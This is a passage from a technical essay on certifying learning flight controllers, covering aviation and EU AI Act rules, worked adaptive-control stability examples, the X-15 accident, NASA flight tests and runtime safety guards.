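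After an accident, investigators have to know which controller was flying the aircraft. They can rebuild a frozen controller exactly from its version number. If the controller keeps learning, the flight recorder has to keep either the weights or every input since a known starting point. For a network with 10,000 four-byte weights that updates 50 times a second, recording the weights after every update takes 7.2 gigabytes an hour. Ordinary memory can hold that, so storage alone is a weak reason to freeze the controller.

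It is harder to act on what the investigators find. If a frozen version has a fault, the manufacturer knows that every aircraft with that version number has it too, and can ground or update them all. With a fleet of learners, engineers would have to examine the weights on each aircraft, which might change again before they finished. (A shared version has its own cost, since one hidden fault can affect the whole fleet.)

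Aviation regulation also relies on someone taking responsibility for the design. The FAA assigns this responsibility to the system designer and the AI developer, and it avoids calling AI a copilot because the term blurs who is accountable. An organisation can examine a frozen controller before accepting responsibility for it, but the designer of a controller that keeps learning has to accept responsibility for every version the learning rule might produce, including those nobody has seen. A proof about the learning rule could justify doing so, but only for the plants and disturbances the proof covers.

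A neural network is still hard to approve after its weights are frozen. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that developers have to connect their software's behaviour to documented requirements and test each one. Training breaks this connection because nobody can derive thousands of individual weights from a requirement about the aircraft. The FAA therefore considers its existing software guidance inadequate even for AI that stops learning before deployment. In 2024, it thought that agreed methods for highly critical systems of this kind might be possible in three to five years.

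### Which algorithms fit the certification process

The avionics company Rockwell Collins and the research firm SIFT studied these difficulties for NASA. *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) explains that civil certification is based on the idea that engineers must completely specify and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates. It sorts adaptive and intelligent algorithms by approach and identifies the certification gaps for each.

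Some adaptive algorithms come much closer to meeting this condition than others. Gain scheduling can meet it because every set of gains exists before the first flight. A controller that adapts one gain within a limiter partly meets it. Engineers can prove the whole permitted range safe in advance, but they can't predict which gain will be active at a given moment. The L1 controllers that Ortega and Panteley analysed come fairly close because, if the loop stays bounded, the controllers' commands approach those of a fixed controller that engineers can examine beforehand.

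The condition is much harder to meet when every layer of a deep network adapts, because engineers would have to show in advance that the weights will stay near good values even after damage they haven't seen before.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also consider software that makes high-level decisions on uncrewed aircraft. A route planner that never changes during operation could still fail the condition, because it has to plan sensibly in situations that nobody listed. Freezing the software gives engineers something to verify before operation, but they may still lack a complete specification to verify it against.

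Rushby (2008), in *How Do We Certify For The Unexpected?*, describes a trend towards settling the final form of flight software later, with adaptive systems at the far end. Even without learning, engineers already configure some systems when they load the software, and some systems reconfigure themselves after a fault. Certifiers nevertheless expect to examine what he calls the "whole, finished system".

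### What the aviation rules say about learning in flight

The FAA has not banned learning in flight, but has no established method for approving it. The FAA writes in the roadmap that nobody can qualify each version of a learning system, so safety assurance has to address the learning itself. Developers must either include assurance in the learning process, which could mean proving the learning rule, or build it into the operating environment, which could mean guarding the learner. The FAA adds that learning systems may need new regulations, for example on active monitoring or recurrent certification.

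The agency has postponed the work for now. It gives learning systems a lower priority and expected them to remain at its "discovery" stage of research for more than three years from 2024. It also planned position papers for early 2026 on particular uses of machine learning. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts on 28 September 2026.

Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are writing guidelines that manufacturers could follow to gain approval for machine learning. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, restricts the first issue to non-adaptive models trained by supervised learning (on examples with known correct answers). The committee excludes online learning to limit risk.

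The first issue also covers components only up to development assurance level C, which is for components whose failure would have major consequences. Levels B and A are for hazardous and catastrophic failures, respectively. A flight controller whose failure could by itself cause the loss of the aircraft would be at level A, so the first issue would not cover it even if its weights were frozen.

The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The committee plans to add reinforcement learning in a second issue, and a report on what this would require is due in June 2027. Adding reinforcement learning need not lead to learning in flight, because engineers can train a controller this way in a simulator and then freeze it.

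The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes the firmest position, telling the trade publisher Halldale in *Navigating the Runway* that online learning during operations is "not permitted in certified environments" at this stage. Developers have to train systems offline and introduce updates through controlled, documented changes. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for general standards on trustworthy AI. A blog post, 120magl's *Christmas Challenge*, says the proposal excludes online learning from its scope, along with systems whose failure could be catastrophic. If that is right, the proposal provides no way to approve a learning flight controller, which has much the same effect as a ban.

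The proposal is not yet a rule. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general standards to specific areas of aviation.

EASA also publishes concept papers, which give technical guidance before it makes rules. The second issue covered AI that assists people or works alongside them. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August on a draft of the third, which adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", which may have no human user. The announcement does not mention online learning. Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals before 2035 for AI that works jointly with people or makes decisions they can override.

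### Changes agreed in advance

Medical device regulation in the United States allows a compromise between a frozen product and one that changes freely. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each one.

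In its December 2024 guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, the FDA recommends that a plan describe the planned modifications, give a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their effects. The modifications should be specific and few enough for the manufacturer to verify, and the device must keep its intended use.

The FDA wrote this guidance for medical devices, but its structure suits a controller too. Take the plant with a coefficient of 1.2, gusts of up to 1 and a limit of 5 on the deviation. A plan for its controller might contain these entries:

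| Part of the plan | Entry for the controller |
|---|---|
| Permitted modifications | The gain k may take any value from 0.4 to 2.0, and nothing else may change |
| Data and retraining | Engineers estimate the plant from recorded flights with a stated minimum of variety |
| Acceptance test | The new gain must give \|1.2x + u\| ≤ 4 for every x between −5 and 5 |
| Update procedure | The operator installs the gain between flights, records the version and watches for large deviations |
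| Impact assessment | Engineers compare the old and new versions and examine the combined effect of several changes |

A different update procedure could let the gain change more often. The FDA's guidance covers modifications installed automatically or manually. If a program ran the acceptance test 50 times a second and installed every gain that passed, the plan would amount to continuous learning inside a limiter. This works here because the test only compares two numbers and covers any sequence of gains. A deep network might need minutes of verification and fresh test data for each version, so a plan for it would in practice permit only planned releases.

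Under Article 43 of the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after any substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation at the first assessment. The provider must also document how the system will keep meeting the requirements. The Act therefore allows continuous learning if the provider can describe its results beforehand, which is about as hard as specifying a safe range of learned parameters.

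Article 15 also requires reducing, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs from such a system will influence its later inputs. An adaptive controller faces a similar risk, because a wrong command changes the data it learns from next.

Aircraft manufacturers can't yet rely on Article 43's allowance for changes agreed in advance, because most of the Act does not apply to aircraft directly. Article 108 instead requires future aviation rules to take account of Chapter III, Section 2, and EASA drafted NPA 2025-07 in response to that section. Section 2 includes Article 15, but Article 43 is in Section 5, so its allowance does not automatically apply to aircraft.

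The EU has also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amending both the AI Act and the EU's aviation safety regulation. The final law entered into force on 27 July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

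### What a frozen controller gives up

The plant keeps changing after the controller stops learning. Suppose engineers freeze the gain at 1.0 for the plant in the table. The argument that the deviation stays within 5 then holds for any coefficient up to 1.8. If wear raises the coefficient by 0.03 a month, the guarantee no longer holds after 20 months.

Planned releases can keep up with slow wear if approval is quick enough. With a new release every year and six months to approve each one, the data behind a gain are 18 months old when the next gain replaces it. The coefficient has risen by 0.54 by then, which is within the allowance of 0.6. If approval takes a year, the data are 24 months old at replacement and the coefficient has risen by 0.72, which exceeds the allowance. A slow approval process can therefore make a frozen controller less safe. A single gain for the whole fleet also has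 to suit aircraft that have worn by different amounts.

Releasing updated controllers on a schedule doesn't help when an aircraft is suddenly damaged. In the pitch example, the aircraft with the broken tail exceeds its ten-degree limit under the frozen gain but recovers under the learning controller. A regulator who keeps the learning controller off that aircraft prevents accidents caused by learning, but accepts the risk of accidents like this one.

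Which kind is more common depends on three numbers. Let p be the chance per hour of damage that would defeat the frozen controller, s the share of those aircraft that the learner would save, and q the chance per hour that learning itself causes a loss. Learning reduces the total number of losses only if

p·s > q

Suppose p is 10⁻⁸ and s is one half. Then q has to be below 5 × 10⁻⁹. Showing this with 95% confidence by flying would take about 600 million hours without such a loss, which is 200 years for the fleet of 1,000 aircraft. Nobody has a reliable figure for p either if it includes damage that no one has listed. A regulator who wants evidence before approval will therefore tend to freeze the controller, even if the learner would save more aircraft than it lost.

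Engaging the learner only after damage lowers q, but q then depends on false alarms. If false alarms engage the learner once in 100,000 hours, and one in a thousand of those engagements causes the loss of the aircraft, q is 10⁻⁸, which is still too high. Rushby, in *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, doubts that anyone could certify an automatic switchover, and he thinks pilots would never use a manual one.

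He is also sceptical of the accidents that supporters cite as evidence for adaptive control. One is the DC-10 at Sioux City, whose crew steered with engine thrust after losing all hydraulic power. Another is a Boeing 737 that crashed near Pittsburgh after its rudder swung hard to one side. In both cases, he would prefer a better aircraft. He blames adaptive control for the crash of an X-15 research aircraft, which killed its pilot.

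Building a better aircraft works well against failures that investigators have already explained, but less well against unexpected ones. Rushby's stronger argument is that engineers can hardly state useful assumptions about damage, because even a lost control surface might have come off cleanly or be flapping loose. He concludes that the certifier may as well assume an undamaged aircraft. The certifier would then give the learning controller no credit for handling the emergencies that were the reason to install it.

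He finds learning more attractive in ordinary flight, inside a Simplex guard. An aircraft may need as many as 30 gain schedules, and engineers have to certify each one. With a guard, they could certify fewer and cruder controllers that only have to be safe, and let the learner improve the aircraft's trim. This also suggests an answer to the FAA's question about run-time guards, why a backup that guarantees safety isn't the primary controller. The backup may fly the aircraft less well. In a desperate emergency, the crew could switch the guard off and let the learner try to save the aircraft, but that would bring back the switchover that Rushby thinks nobody can certify.

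## Do the assumptions of a stability proof hold on a real machine?

Anyone who relies on a proof about a learning rule also relies on its assumptions about the aircraft. Adaptive-control theorists think they can make those assumptions realistic enough to trust. People who prefer guards or frozen controllers mostly doubt it. The one-variable plant from the theorists' own proof is enough to show why:

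dx/dt = ax + u, u = −kx, dk/dt = γx²

The proof says that the deviation x tends to zero and the gain k settles, for every a and every γ. Now add a steady disturbance d, such as the pitching moment from cargo that has shifted:

dx/dt = (a − k)x + d

The deviation can no longer reach zero. Once k exceeds a, x stays close to d/(k − a), and the learning rule keeps raising the gain at a rate of γd²/(k − a)². Integrating this gives

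(k − a)³ ≈ 3γd²t

so k rises without limit, although more and more slowly. In the model this does no harm, because a higher gain only makes the deviation smaller.

A real elevator takes time to move. Suppose the command passes through two lags of 0.1 seconds each, and a = 1. With k held fixed, the characteristic polynomial of the loop is

0.01s³ + 0.19s² + 0.8s + (k − 1)

and the standard test for a cubic shows that the loop is stable only for k between 1 and 16.2. With γ = d = 1, the gain passes that limit after about 20 minutes:

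| Time | Gain k | Deviation x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 6.6 | 0.18 |
| 5 minutes | 10.7 | 0.10 |
| 10 minutes | 13.2 | 0.08 |
| 19.5 minutes | 16.2 | 0.07, then a growing oscillation |

The oscillation has a period of about 0.7 seconds. As it grows, it drives the gain up faster, so the loop does not recover. An engineer who recorded only the deviation would have seen the controller improve for nearly 20 minutes.

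The proof was valid, but its model left out the lags and the disturbance. Either omission alone would have been harmless. Without the disturbance, the gain would have settled far below 16.2, and without the lags, any gain above 1 would have kept the system stable. Testing the assumptions one at a time would have missed the fault.

### The counterexamples of the 1980s

Charles Rohrs and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this problem famous in papers from 1982 and 1985. They simulated adaptive controllers whose stability proofs had been published. The controllers were designed for a first-order plant, 2/(s + 1), but the simulated plant also contained the factor 229/(s² + 30s + 229). This factor adds a fast, well-damped response, much like two lags of 0.07 seconds each, and many engineers would leave it out of a design model.

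Rohrs and colleagues made the loop fail by adding a sine wave at 16.1 radians per second to the command. At that frequency, the complete plant delays a wave by exactly half a cycle, so stronger feedback enlarges the oscillation instead of reducing it. The learning rule responds to the larger error by strengthening the feedback again. The loop also failed when they kept the command constant and added a small sinusoidal disturbance to the output. The gains then drifted until the loop became unstable. They concluded that such algorithms would probably become unstable on physical systems if engineers used them as published.

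NASA still listed both mechanisms as problems decades later. *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems* (Nguyen, 2018) shows that a bounded disturbance can make an adaptive parameter grow without bound, and that a command at the critical frequency can cause instability. Nguyen calls adaptive control "inherently non-robust".

Control theorists replied in two ways. First, Karl Åström argued in 1983 that the commands in the counterexamples were badly chosen, because they varied too little at the low frequencies where the first-order model was accurate. With suitable commands, the data would keep the parameters near good values. This is a fair analysis of the simulations, but it adds an assumption about which commands the pilot will give.

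The other response was to change the learning rule by adding dead zones, leakage or projection, or by dividing each correction by the size of the signals. Proofs for these modified rules allow for bounded disturbances and some unmodelled dynamics. In the drift example, a leak that changes the rule to dk/dt = x² − 0.01k stops the gain at 5.3, well within the stable range. But the same leak is too weak to keep the gain in that range if the disturbance exceeds about 6.1. If the disturbance stops, the gain falls below 1, and the deviation can then jump to nearly 1 before the gain recovers.

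A cap on the gain works for a disturbance of any size. With a = 1, a cap of 10 is well below the stability limit of 16.2. But if damage raises a to 3, the limit with the two lags falls to 9.8, so the cap is too high.

These repairs work on Rohrs and colleagues' examples, but each requires a numerical value for something the original proof left out. Nguyen adds that the repairs make the controller follow commands less closely, and that stability can still be a problem if the aircraft's dynamics change substantially in abnormal operation. Damage is the most obvious example.

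### Data with too little variety

Åström's reply depends on persistent excitation. Suppose a learner fits its parameters to a list of measurements φ(t). The data are persistently exciting if there are a window length T and a constant c > 0 such that, for every starting time t,

∫ φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ ds ≥ cI, integrating from t to t + T

Persistent excitation means that every combination of the parameters has a noticeable effect on the data within every time window. In the standard schemes, the parameter errors then shrink exponentially, which gives the loop some tolerance for small disturbances and unmodelled dynamics. Proofs that don't assume persistent excitation still show that the ideal loop is stable, but they don't guarantee this tolerance. If some combination of parameters has no effect on the data, a small disturbance or noise can move it a long way before anyone notices.

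Feedback control tends to remove the variety in the data that learning needs. Suppose an aircraft's pitching acceleration is p₁α + p₂δ, where α is the angle of attack and δ is the elevator angle. If the autopilot always sets δ = −2α, the acceleration is (p₁ − 2p₂)α, and the data determine only p₁ − 2p₂. If the true values of p₁ and p₂ are 3 and 1, estimates of 1 and 0 fit the data just as well. But if the autopilot later changes to δ = −3α, the true acceleration is zero, while the predicted acceleration is α.

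Tiwari shows that learning can make no progress in such cases. He used recursive least squares, the estimation method in many indirect controllers, to estimate five unknown parameters. He chose every input vector at right angles to the vector of true parameters, so the output was always zero. The initial estimate, with every parameter at zero, fit those data perfectly, so the error in the parameters stayed at 100% however many steps he ran.

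He then made the inputs fluctuate by 0.1%, and a 10% error remained after 10,000 steps. At 50 updates a second, those steps take 200 seconds of flight, but the damaged aircraft in the pitch example has only 2.5 seconds.

Tiwari found that his models of indirect and hybrid flight controllers produced data that lined up in almost exactly this way. Multiplying the data by a large factor made the estimates converge faster. In least squares, this scaling has the same effect as giving less weight to the initial guess. It helps in a simulation without noise, but with real sensors it would also let early noise move the estimates further.

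A controller can stop learning because it controls the aircraft well. Jacklin and colleagues explain that its commands then hardly change, while sensor noise makes the aircraft appear to move. The learning algorithm then relates tiny changes in the commands to random changes in the measurements, and its estimates of the controls' effects tend towards zero. Engineers can pause the learning or add test signals, but Jacklin and colleagues consider both very difficult to verify analytically.

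### Faster learning and more oscillation

More speed is not a simple cure for slow learning. Take an aircraft with some natural damping and an unknown constant pitching moment w, and let the controller learn an estimate ŵ:

dx/dt = −2x + w + u, u = −ŵ, dŵ/dt = γx

The function V = x²/2 + (ŵ − w)²/(2γ) falls at the rate 2x², so the usual proof applies for every γ above zero. But once w is constant, the two equations combine into

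d²x/dt² + 2·dx/dt + γx = 0

which is the equation of a damped spring. A larger γ makes the spring stiffer without adding any damping. The table gives the effect for a moment of size 1 that appears suddenly. The first two results are for the model without lags, and the noise is equally strong at all frequencies.

| Adaptation gain γ | Peak deviation | Noise in the command, relative to γ = 1 | Loop with two lags of 0.1 s |
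|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 1 | Stable |
| 10 | 0.21 | 5.3 | Stable, but close to the limit of 11.9 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 46 | Unstable |

Raising γ from 1 to 10 reduces the peak by less than half, but makes the command more than five times as noisy. The designer has to choose γ based on the actuator's speed and the sensors' noise, neither of which appears in the proof.

Nguyen reports the same conflict in flight control. He also says that standard Lyapunov theory can't be used to measure how close a system is to instability, so engineers need other tools for that. He thinks some of the theory's predictions are too cautious to be practical.

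### The X-15 accident

The most serious failure of an adaptive controller in flight happened on 15 November 1967, when the third X-15 broke up and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew to the edge of space. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) called the 1967 crash the only aerospace accident in which the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system died.

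The controller, Honeywell's MH-96, compared the aircraft's rotation with the response of a simple reference model and multiplied the difference by a gain, without using a neural network. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the system raised the gain until the loop began to oscillate on the verge of instability, then adjusted it to keep the oscillation small. The designers had no stability theorem for this rule, which depended on the assumption that the measured oscillation showed whether the gain was too high.

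That assumption failed in both directions. Pilot commands, turbulence and electrical noise could look like the start of an oscillation and lower the gain when the loop was in no danger of becoming unstable. On one flight, electrical noise degraded the system so badly that the pilot switched to manual control of the thrusters. Large signals could also saturate the electronics and mask a real oscillation, so that the gain rose past the stable limit. On two flights, the X-15 briefly became uncontrollable in roll because it used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll, and pitch was using all the available control.

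There was also a lot of play in the control linkages, so small commands didn't move the surfaces and the loop was effectively open. During re-entry, the gain stayed at its maximum after the air had become dense enough to make that value unstable. NASA's engineers discovered this only when they connected the real hardware to a simulator, after they had already run computer studies and flown a system based on the same ideas in an F-101.

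The system flew 65 times. Pilots preferred it to the fixed-gain system in thin air, where it damped oscillations earlier in re-entry, and rated the two about the same in most other phases of flight.

The accident began with an electrical fault. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The X-15 separates from its B-52 carrier at 45,000 feet |
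| 10:31:07 | The motor of a wingtip experiment starts arcing and disturbs the electrical system for nearly three minutes |
| 10:31:28 | Adams reports malfunction lights for the computer and instruments |
| 10:33:05 | He switches to manual control of the thrusters |
| 10:33:25 | Ground control tells him that he is in "real good shape" |
| 10:34:01 | He reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft comes out of the spin into an inverted dive |
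| 10:34:37 | The adaptive system begins to oscillate, driving the control surfaces at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

The adaptive system therefore did not start the emergency. Managers had not required environmental tests of the wingtip equipment. The main attitude display had two modes, and the evidence suggests Adams responded to the unusual one as if it were the normal one. Barshi and colleagues think the flight would very probably have been recoverable if ground control had ended the mission when the malfunctions appeared.

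The adaptive system's role is clearest after the spin. Barshi and colleagues attribute the destruction of the aircraft to loads from the oscillating control surfaces. In their view, the oscillation would probably not have happened if Adams had disengaged the system, as he was supposed to, when he took manual control. In NASA's slightly different 1971 account, saturation removed the damping and control, so the violent motions left over from the spin continued until they exceeded the structure's limits. In both accounts, the controller failed after the aircraft had come out of the spin. Rushby's verdict that adaptive control caused the crash is therefore too simple, although the controller probably removed the last chance of recovery.

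In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky asked whether modern theory would have saved the aircraft. They had no flight recordings of the crash, so they reconstructed events from the radio transcript. They modeled the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface. Their simulation of the MH-96 reproduced the drift in heading, the spin and the oscillating gains. It didn't reproduce the excessive wing-rocking before the spin or the real aircraft's recovery from the spin.

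They then replaced the MH-96 with a controller based on a Lyapunov proof. Its gains were scheduled for different flight conditions, and an adaptive part allowed for lost control effectiveness and the limited travel of the control surfaces. In the simulation, the new controller recovered and completed the manoeuvre. Dydek and colleagues concluded that with such a controller all 200 or so X-15 flights would have been safe. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010) extends this work and again analyses how the controller and aircraft might have interacted.

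This is good evidence that the newer design handles a sudden loss of effectiveness better than the MH-96, but the claim about every flight goes much further than a simulation can support. The simulated fault had the same form as the uncertainty in the proof, and the model ignored the dynamics of the rate sensors. The design accounted for limits on how far the control surfaces could move, but NASA attributes the instability to limits on how fast they could move and to saturated electronics. Arcing equipment on the aircraft could also have given the new controller bad measurements.

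A related proof, in *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling* by Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, shows that the loop's signals stay bounded if the commands vary slowly enough. That assumption may be reasonable for a planned climb, but a pilot recovering from a spin may have to move the stick abruptly.

### NASA's F-15 and F/A-18 flights

NASA returned to adaptive control in the 2000s when it flew a modified F-15 with a neural-network controller of the type Tiwari later analysed. John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes reported in 2007 that in formation flights with a simulated frozen stabilator, the network generally improved the pitch response, but the pilots tended to make the aircraft oscillate in roll.

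Nguyen describes these as pilot-induced oscillations, in which a pilot's delayed corrections add to the motion they are meant to stop. A pilot also learns how the aircraft responds and changes technique, so both the pilot and the controller were learning. Nguyen thinks adaptive control can't mature unless engineers include the pilot's behaviour in their analysis. A Lyapunov proof that treats the pilot's command as an outside signal leaves this behaviour out.

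The next project used much simpler learning. NASA tested it on a full-scale F/A-18 in flights that ended in January 2011, and Pavlock, Larson and Less, in *Flight Test Approach to Adaptive Control Research*, explain that they wanted to know whether engineers could test a very simple adaptive controller adequately with traditional methods and still gain a useful amount of safety. They compared three versions:

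| Version | What adapts |
|---|---|
| Simplest | One gain in pitch and one in roll |
| Intermediate | The same gains, with an extra term that responds to undesirable aircraft motion |
| Most complex | The same as the intermediate version, with a second gain per axis to reduce coupling between pitch and roll |

Five pilots flew ten research flights. They followed another aircraft in formation and tracked one through 2 g turns, while software simulated failures such as reduced pitch or roll damping. All three versions had less tracking error than a fixed controller. The more complex versions did better when roll damping was reduced, but the three were hard to tell apart when pitch damping was reduced. Pilots consistently rated the handling of the most complex version above that of the other two. It brought the ratings back to those of a healthy aircraft for failures that made roll inputs disturb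 pitch, but in the damping tests its ratings were still worse than a healthy aircraft's, and the pilots had to work harder.

The engineers limited the tests to speeds and altitudes at which even a sudden full deflection of a control surface would not overload the aircraft. Software disengaged the research system if the aircraft left that range, and a limiter restricted how quickly the commands could change. The standard flight computers remained available to take over. These precautions made the tests safer, but they also kept the aircraft away from the extreme conditions in which the X-15 had failed.

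While getting into position for the tracking tasks in flight, pilots noticed small, unwanted pitch movements that had not appeared in simulation. The simulator sessions had concentrated on the tasks and often left out the manoeuvres between them. Pavlock and colleagues recommend simulating the complete flight and using pilots with a wide range of techniques.

Newer flights have tested more extensive learning on smaller machines, such as the Neural-Fly drone and the quadrotor on which He, Choudhary and Shi adapted a whole network. These flights involved real motors, delays and sensor noise, so they are better evidence than simulation that the designs tolerate such effects. But the flights lasted only minutes, and the drones were undamaged. For larger vehicles, NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* says the adaptive control system planned for the Space Launch System,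 a large rocket, borrows ideas from the X-15.

### What successful flights show

A successful flight shows that the learning rule tolerated the conditions of that flight, but the proof's assumptions may still have been false, because an aircraft can fly well while its controller's parameters drift.

This is why flight length matters. An average free flight of the X-15 lasted about 12 minutes. If the controller in the drift example flew for 12 minutes at a time and started each flight with its original gain, k would reach only about 13.9, below 16.2. Any number of such flights would succeed, but a 20-minute flight would end in an oscillation.

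A small number of successful flights also can't rule out a high failure rate. If ten flights under identical conditions all succeed, an engineer can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 26% of such flights would fail. The X-15's adaptive system had flown 64 times without losing the aircraft. By the same calculation, the chance of a loss on the next flight was below 4.6%, provided that it resembled the earlier ones, but it carried equipment that had never operated at high altitude.

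Tests can be much more informative if they target the proof's assumptions. Engineers could start by measuring the sensors' noise and the actuators' delay, play and maximum speed on the real hardware, then check that the proof covers those values. Gibson and Annaswamy did something similar in simulation when they designed an adaptive controller for a model without structural flexing and then evaluated it with flexing and time delays included.

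Engineers could record both the aircraft's motion and the learned parameters during flight. In the drift example, the deviation shrinks throughout the first five minutes, but the recorded gain rises from 6.6 to 10.7 between the first minute and the fifth, which is a clear warning.

They could also deliberately reduce the safety margin. The example's loop can tolerate an extra delay of about 0.08 seconds after one minute, but only about 0.03 after five. Adding a delay of 0.05 seconds at the five-minute mark would therefore cause a growing oscillation almost at once, instead of after another 15 minutes. A crewed aircraft would need a backup controller and plenty of altitude for such a test, but a small drone would need much less protection.

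In the most convincing test, the theorists would state before the flight the largest disturbance, the longest delay and the fastest learning that their controller could tolerate. Other engineers would then test it up to and beyond those limits, with several pilots and over flights long enough for slow drift to appear. If the controller remained stable up to those limits on many different machines, that would be strong evidence for the theorists' view. A failure inside the limits would show that the model had left out something important. None of the flights described here tested a proof in this way.

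To study damage, tests would have to use real failures instead of simulated ones, for example by flying small uncrewed aircraft with part of a wing or tail missing. Software can imitate a loss of roll damping, but the wing is still whole and bends as it did before. A torn wing can change the structural bending, the airflow and the sensor readings together. Such combinations matter because the failure in the drift example required two omissions at once.

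## Does the guard stay sound when the machine itself changes?

A guard requires no proof about the learner, but it relies on a model of the machine. Engineers want learning controllers mainly for when the machine has changed, which is also when the guard's model may be wrong. Supporters of guards expect to handle such errors with a safety margin or a model that learns during operation. How well either works depends on how suddenly the machine changes.

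The guarded aircraft followed x(next) = 1.2x + u, where x is the deviation, limited to ten degrees, and u is the correction, limited to 1 in size. Its fallback controller could recover from any deviation up to 5. Suppose damage raises the coefficient from 1.2 to 1.3. Full correction now reduces a positive deviation only if 1.3x − 1 is less than x, so the largest recoverable deviation falls to 1/0.3, or about 3.33.

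A guard that still uses the coefficient 1.2 accepts a deviation of 4 degrees, because its model predicts that full correction will reduce it to 3.8. On the damaged aircraft, full correction instead gives 4.2, then 4.46 and 4.80, and the deviation passes 10 degrees at the ninth step. Without sensor noise, the guard could calculate the new coefficient from the first of these measurements, but by then no command can save the aircraft.

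Damage can also weaken the elevator. If the coefficient is a, the elevator can deliver at most b, and gusts add up to g, the limit is (b − g)/(a − 1):

| Coefficient a | Elevator limit b | Recoverable deviation, no gusts | With gusts of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 1.3 | 1 | 3.33 | 2.67 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.67 | 1 |

### A wide bound or a learned one

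A designer who expects damage to raise the coefficient to 1.3 at most can allow for it from the first flight. The guard then accepts a command only if the next deviation would stay within 3.33 for every coefficient from 1.2 to 1.3. The earlier safety proof covers both the intact and the damaged aircraft, whenever the damage occurs. But this cuts the intact aircraft's range of allowed deviations by a third for its whole life. Allowing for a coefficient of 1.5 would cut the original range by 60%, and the guard would still fail if damage raised the coefficient above the chosen maximum.

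*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) describes the same dilemma. A wide bound on the model's error shrinks the safe set and restricts the learner, while a narrow one may not contain the real error. The paper proposes learning the bound from flight data, starting wide and tightening it as more data arrives.

This works for quantities that are unknown at takeoff but then stay constant, such as the weight of a payload. It also works for slow wear. If the coefficient rises by 0.03 over a month, the recoverable limit falls from 5 to 4.35 in that time, and a guard that re-estimates the coefficient every week can easily keep up.

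Even if the guard learns the present coefficient, it still has to allow for sudden damage. Suppose its estimate of 1.2 is certain to be correct, and it lets the deviation reach 4. If the coefficient jumps to 1.3 at that moment, the aircraft is lost, however fast the guard learns. To survive a jump at any time, the aircraft must always stay within 3.33, which is the limit the wide bound already sets.

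Damage and large deviations tend to come together, because the gust or collision that breaks a tail can also push the nose off course. This weakens the argument that learned bounds are adequate because the aircraft would rarely be beyond 3.33. If it spent 1% of its time there and damage struck at random, a guard that handled every other case would lose one damaged aircraft in 100. That may be good enough for a small drone, but the link between damage and deviation would tend to raise the share lost.

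### Gaussian processes and the smoothness they need

In *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) point out that a finite set of data can't capture everything a system might do, so a guarantee for unseen states needs a further assumption. They sort existing guarantees by whether they rest on statistics, on limits to how fast a function can vary, or on known structure in the plant. They add that the mismatch between a model learned from data and the real system is still hard to quantify.

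Fisac and colleagues use a Gaussian process, a statistical model of an unknown function. For the aircraft, the unknown function is the model error d(x) in

x(next) = 1.2x + u + d(x)

After the damage, d(x) = 0.1x. Before any data, the Gaussian process treats d(x) at each state as a normal random variable with mean zero and standard deviation s. The errors at two states x and x₁ have the correlation

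r = exp(−(x − x₁)²/(2ℓ²))

so nearby states have similar errors, and the length ℓ sets how near is near. After an exact measurement d₁ at x₁, the estimate for x has

mean r·d₁ and standard deviation s·√(1 − r²)

The 95% confidence interval runs 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean.

Suppose s = 0.5 and the guard measures an error of 0.2 at a deviation of 2. It must then bound the error at a deviation of 4, where the true error is 0.4. With ℓ = 1, the interval runs from −0.94 to 1.00. This contains the true error but is too wide to use, since a push of 1.00 would cancel the elevator's full strength. With ℓ = 10, the interval runs from 0.00 to 0.39, which is narrow enough to use but just misses the true error.

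Fisac and colleagues choose the settings that best explain the data. This is sensible, but data from gentle flight may provide little information about how abruptly the airflow changes closer to a stall.

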